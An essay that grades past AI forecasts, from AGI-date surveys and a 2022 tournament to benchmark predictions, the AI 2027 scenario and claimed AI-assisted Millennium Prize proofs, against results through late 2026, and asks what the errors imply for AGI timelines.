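Nobody can score an AGI date such as 2045 before then, but a full probability distribution covers every year, so its early years can be scored sooner. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance that by 2022 machines would do most human professions as well as a typical person. That didn't happen, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect. A sceptic who had said 1% would have scored 0.0001. Both scores look excellent and barely differ, even though one person thought the event ten times as likely as the other did. Early years can only really count against people who were confident that AGI would come soon. Legg's 65% by 2028 will be one of the first forecasts to get an informative score, which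 will be 0.12 if AGI arrives by then and 0.42 if it doesn't.

The next useful test will come in 2030, when forecasts from a 2022 tournament can be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and one question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports a median chance of 1% among superforecasters, 3% among all experts and 9% among AI specialists, only five of whom answered. If Bostrom does affirm it, the superforecasters will have a Brier score of 0.98 and the specialists 0.83 (lower is better), while both will score close to zero if he doesn't.

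The tournament also asked when one system would pass four tests much like those Metaculus uses for "weakly general" AI. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' was 2046. If a system passed all four tests before 2035, the superforecasters would be clearly wrong. In October 2022, Metaculus users forecast 2028 for Metaculus's easier version of the question. Their forecast was again 2028 in July 2026, so it has held up better so far.

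### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be checked yet, so we have to judge accuracy by shorter-term forecasts. Todd collects many of these, including results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey from around the start of 2025 with that year's final scores. The table combines results from both sources with older predictions and some by company leaders. "Too slow" means the forecaster expected less progress than there was.

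| Forecaster | Made | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any human work by 1985 | They couldn't | Too fast |
| 2022 tournament | 2022 | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 (experts) or 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 | Too slow by 5 to 10 years |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human within two years | No sign of it by April 2026 | Too fast |
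| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematical problem in about 2054 | 2026 | Too slow by about 28 years |
| Survey median (Epoch AI) | Early 2025 | FrontierMath: 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
| Same | Early 2025 | OSWorld (computer use): 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Same | Early 2025 | Cybench (cybersecurity): 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | True only at some companies | Too fast |
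| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Altman | June 2025 | Systems that produce new insights, likely in 2026 | This year's proofs | About right |
| Todd | August 2025 | FrontierMath: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Todd | August 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro: 23% by end of 2026 | At least 33% by end of 2025 | Too slow |
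| Most of the panel | 2025 | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too slow |
| Superforecasters | 2025–26 | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| Altman | October 2025 | An AI research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI says it has one | Right, on OpenAI's own definition |
| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3 h 6 min by 8 May | Probably too slow |
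| Most forecasters | 2025 | No large effect on GDP or employment yet | None | Right |

Todd says AI had reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2025, but another published figure is 33%. In the benchmark's June 2025 launch paper, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Todd's number may therefore be for a different difficulty level from the one the panel was forecasting, so 33% is the safer figure. On either figure, AI passed his forecast a year early, and the forecast was at least ten points too low.

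In the FrontierMath rows, people who answered around the start of 2025 got that year's score almost exactly right. Months later, Todd expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than they had for 2025, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The earlier group may have been reacting to OpenAI's announcement that its o3 model had scored 24%. By summer, Epoch AI had tested the released version of o3 and found a score of about 10%, which may have made OpenAI's claim look like hype. Epoch's later correction of faulty problems can't explain the gap between Todd's forecast of 32% and the 94% score of September 2026.

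The time-horizon question doesn't close until 31 December. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, so the panel expected it to slightly more than double by the end of the year. METR's November estimate for the best recent models was about one working week. If that is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of it, as it was for Claude Mythos Preview, then the 80% horizon is nearly eight hours. That would be more than twice the panel's forecast but within Todd's range of five to nine hours. AI would also have nearly reached the eight-hour mark that the median expert expected in 2030.

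Company leaders' predictions are harder to grade because they leave so much undefined. Musk's is the clearest miss. In April 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human the next year or within two years. In October 2026 the Chinese press attributed much the same forecast to him with later dates, "this year or next". Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 didn't specify whose code. AI wrote far less than that across the software industry, but he said that autumn that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. When a forecast doesn't specify the group it covers, the forecaster can usually find one that fits afterwards. Altman's research intern was a target for his own company, which also decided when it had been met.

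### How solid are the mathematical results?

The largest error in the table is the AI researchers' forecast of when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median date was about 2054, according to Todd. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict results of this kind, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". AI has now contributed to claimed solutions of at least two of the seven, so it matters how thoroughly anyone has checked them.

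Both solutions are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. A small part of the software, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the one before. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Even when a proof passes, someone still has to confirm that the statement at the top of the code is the real problem and, if there is also a written paper, that the paper contains the same argument.

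The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach a point where its speed grows without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into the proof checker Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, subject to further scrutiny.

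In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) says this mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, because Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked more thoroughly. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified both the proof and the statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect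 argument. They also worked from an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished further technical checks by 27 November, and that all the main ones succeeded.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) said on 25 November that nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported confirming the statement, but the outside certification had done so four days earlier.

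| | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the code | Yes | Yes, with several independent checkers |
| Outsiders confirm that the code addresses the real problem | Hansen thinks so | Certified on 21 November |
| A written proof matches the code | No | Alpöge published only a four-page note |
| People understand the proof | Mathematicians are still working through it | Nobody fully does |
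| Clay Institute | Has not accepted it | Undecided on the prize in early December |

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Martin Bridson, the Clay Institute's president, as saying the prize rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, told the New York Times he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

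Other recent claims are much less secure. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper on fluids with no external force acting on them, but by 25 November they hadn't released a numerical certificate that the paper depends on. OpenAI says its model has proved part of another Millennium problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examines it.

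The two main results are hard to use for grading the 2054 forecast, because the better-checked proof also had more human help. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a version of the problem he understood, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. OpenAI's agents seem to have done more of the work themselves, but their proof has an unresolved discrepancy. A strict grader could reject both for now. Even then, the forecast would look accurate only if an acceptable proof took a very long time to appear. Claude's earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis failed and produced only a smaller result about the zeta function, which Anthropic described in August, but a proof followed three months later.

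### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes events month by month, so readers can check its predictions as the dates pass. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario using events up to the end of 2025 and concluded that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development that the scenario places two years after its start would take 37 months. By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to Todd, so the same development would take 27 to 34 months.

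Averages like these combine very different results. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, while the worst result was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters said their starting figure for uplift was too high because they published before a METR study found that AI tools were slowing experienced developers down. They later estimated that uplift in late 2025 was about what they had originally believed it was in early 2025. They think the grade is arguably too harsh, since uplift did grow during the year.

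Time horizons are harder to grade because it takes a model to convert the scenario into a number. If AI progressed at the scenario's speed, the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about three working weeks under the original model and about a year under the project's newer one. The lower figure is 15 times the rough estimate of eight hours for current systems. Closing that gap would take about four doublings, or more than a year at the recent rate.

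Todd also notes that the scenario showed what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, and that their median dates were later. The median date usually falls after the most likely one because there are many more ways for a project to run late than early. Progress at 80% of the scenario's pace could therefore be close to what its authors expected overall.

### Was almost everyone too slow?

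Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, so he suggests that when a leader predicted something within six months, it should be expected in six to 18. He places his own forecasts ahead of most of the panel's, but says they were also too slow.

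He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in terms of points gained. A score that doubles every six months from 10% reaches 40% after a year, but someone who saw it rise from 5% to 10% and adds five points every six months will expect 20%.

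Todd graded his own forecasts and had an interest in the result, since people had accused his March 2025 article of repeating industry hype. But he reports his worst forecasts as well as his best, and anyone can check the scores. The small sample is a bigger problem. The outcomes fell within his stated intervals for three of his panel forecasts and outside them for two. If he meant the intervals to contain the truth 80% of the time, he would miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time by chance.

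The misses in the table aren't independent either. Progress on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the Olympiad, the time horizon and the open problems in mathematics has depended heavily on one development, the success of training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If five independent forecasts were each equally likely to err in either direction, all five would underestimate progress only about 3% of the time. If the errors share a single cause, the chance is closer to 50%.

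This also affects which questions people ask. A forecasting question needs a number that somebody will publish, which favours benchmarks, and developers work hardest on tasks with a clear score. Nobody on the panel could have made a gradable forecast in 2025 about whether agents would cope with a client who changes her mind halfway through a project, so the record wouldn't show whether forecasters were too optimistic about that sort of work.

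Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts for 2025 with actual results is direct evidence against the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. The median forecasts were nearly exact on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. In the original write-up, only Cybench was a large miss, but Epoch later corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which raised the error on that forecast from about 6 points to 13. The forecasts still tended to underestimate progress, but by an amount that most forecasters would be happy with.

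Economic forecasts have a mixed record. AI sales and use at work grew faster than forecasters expected, while the prediction that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on GDP or employment has held up, as Todd says. That prediction deserves only modest credit, because predicting no dramatic change in GDP within two years is nearly always right. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

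Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks with checkable answers and how quickly companies would sell it. This error is fairly consistent, and it is larger among people who know little about AI.

### What carries over to AGI dates?

A forecaster who underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks should probably expect AGI sooner than before, but how much sooner depends on why the forecast failed. In spring 2026 the median expert on the panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2030, and expected AGI in 2050 if it comes this century. Suppose AI reaches the first milestone by the end of 2026, after eight months instead of four years. If the experts were wrong only about software, the wait for AGI shortens by a little over three years, to about 2047. If they were wrong by the same factor about everything, all their predicted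 waits shrink sixfold and AGI arrives around 2030. We can't tell from the benchmark record which correction is right.

The 2054 forecast has a similar problem. The same survey's forecast for HLMI, which requires machines to beat people at every task, was 2042. Although the two dates don't strictly contradict each other, hardly anyone can have meant that machines would be better than every mathematician by 2042 and still need another 12 years to solve a famous problem. Many respondents probably gave the mathematics question little thought, in which case their error on it is only weak evidence that their HLMI date is also too late.

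Simon's mistake is a reason for caution in the other direction. Early programs could prove theorems and play passable chess, which people find hard, so it seemed natural to expect machines to soon manage what people find easy. Someone who now infers from the Riemann proof that AI will be able to do every office job by 2028 makes much the same argument. The argument is stronger now because current systems can do far more kinds of work, but the proof itself adds little to it.

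Todd's rule for company leaders is not very useful for long-range forecasts. It can triple the predicted wait, turning six months into six to 18. Applied to Hassabis's latest forecast of "two to three years", it gives any time from 2028 to 2035. The range is so wide mainly because the rule was fitted to a year and a half of product releases and is being applied to events much further off.

Some forecasts are too vague to be checked. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, uses the phrase "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. At the end of 2027, Jensen Huang, who has already announced AGI twice, will be able to say by his own definition that it arrived in time, while anyone whose definition requires machines to do plumbing will be able to say that it didn't.

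The same people have given the Forecasting Research Institute both short-term and long-term forecasts, so it could test how the two are linked. It could rank its panellists by how well they forecast benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026, then compare the AGI dates given by the most and least accurate fifths. If the most accurate panellists said 2035 and the least accurate said 2060, that would be a good reason to move towards the earlier date. If both groups said 2050, knowing who is good at forecasting next year's scores would give us almost no information about when AGI will arrive.
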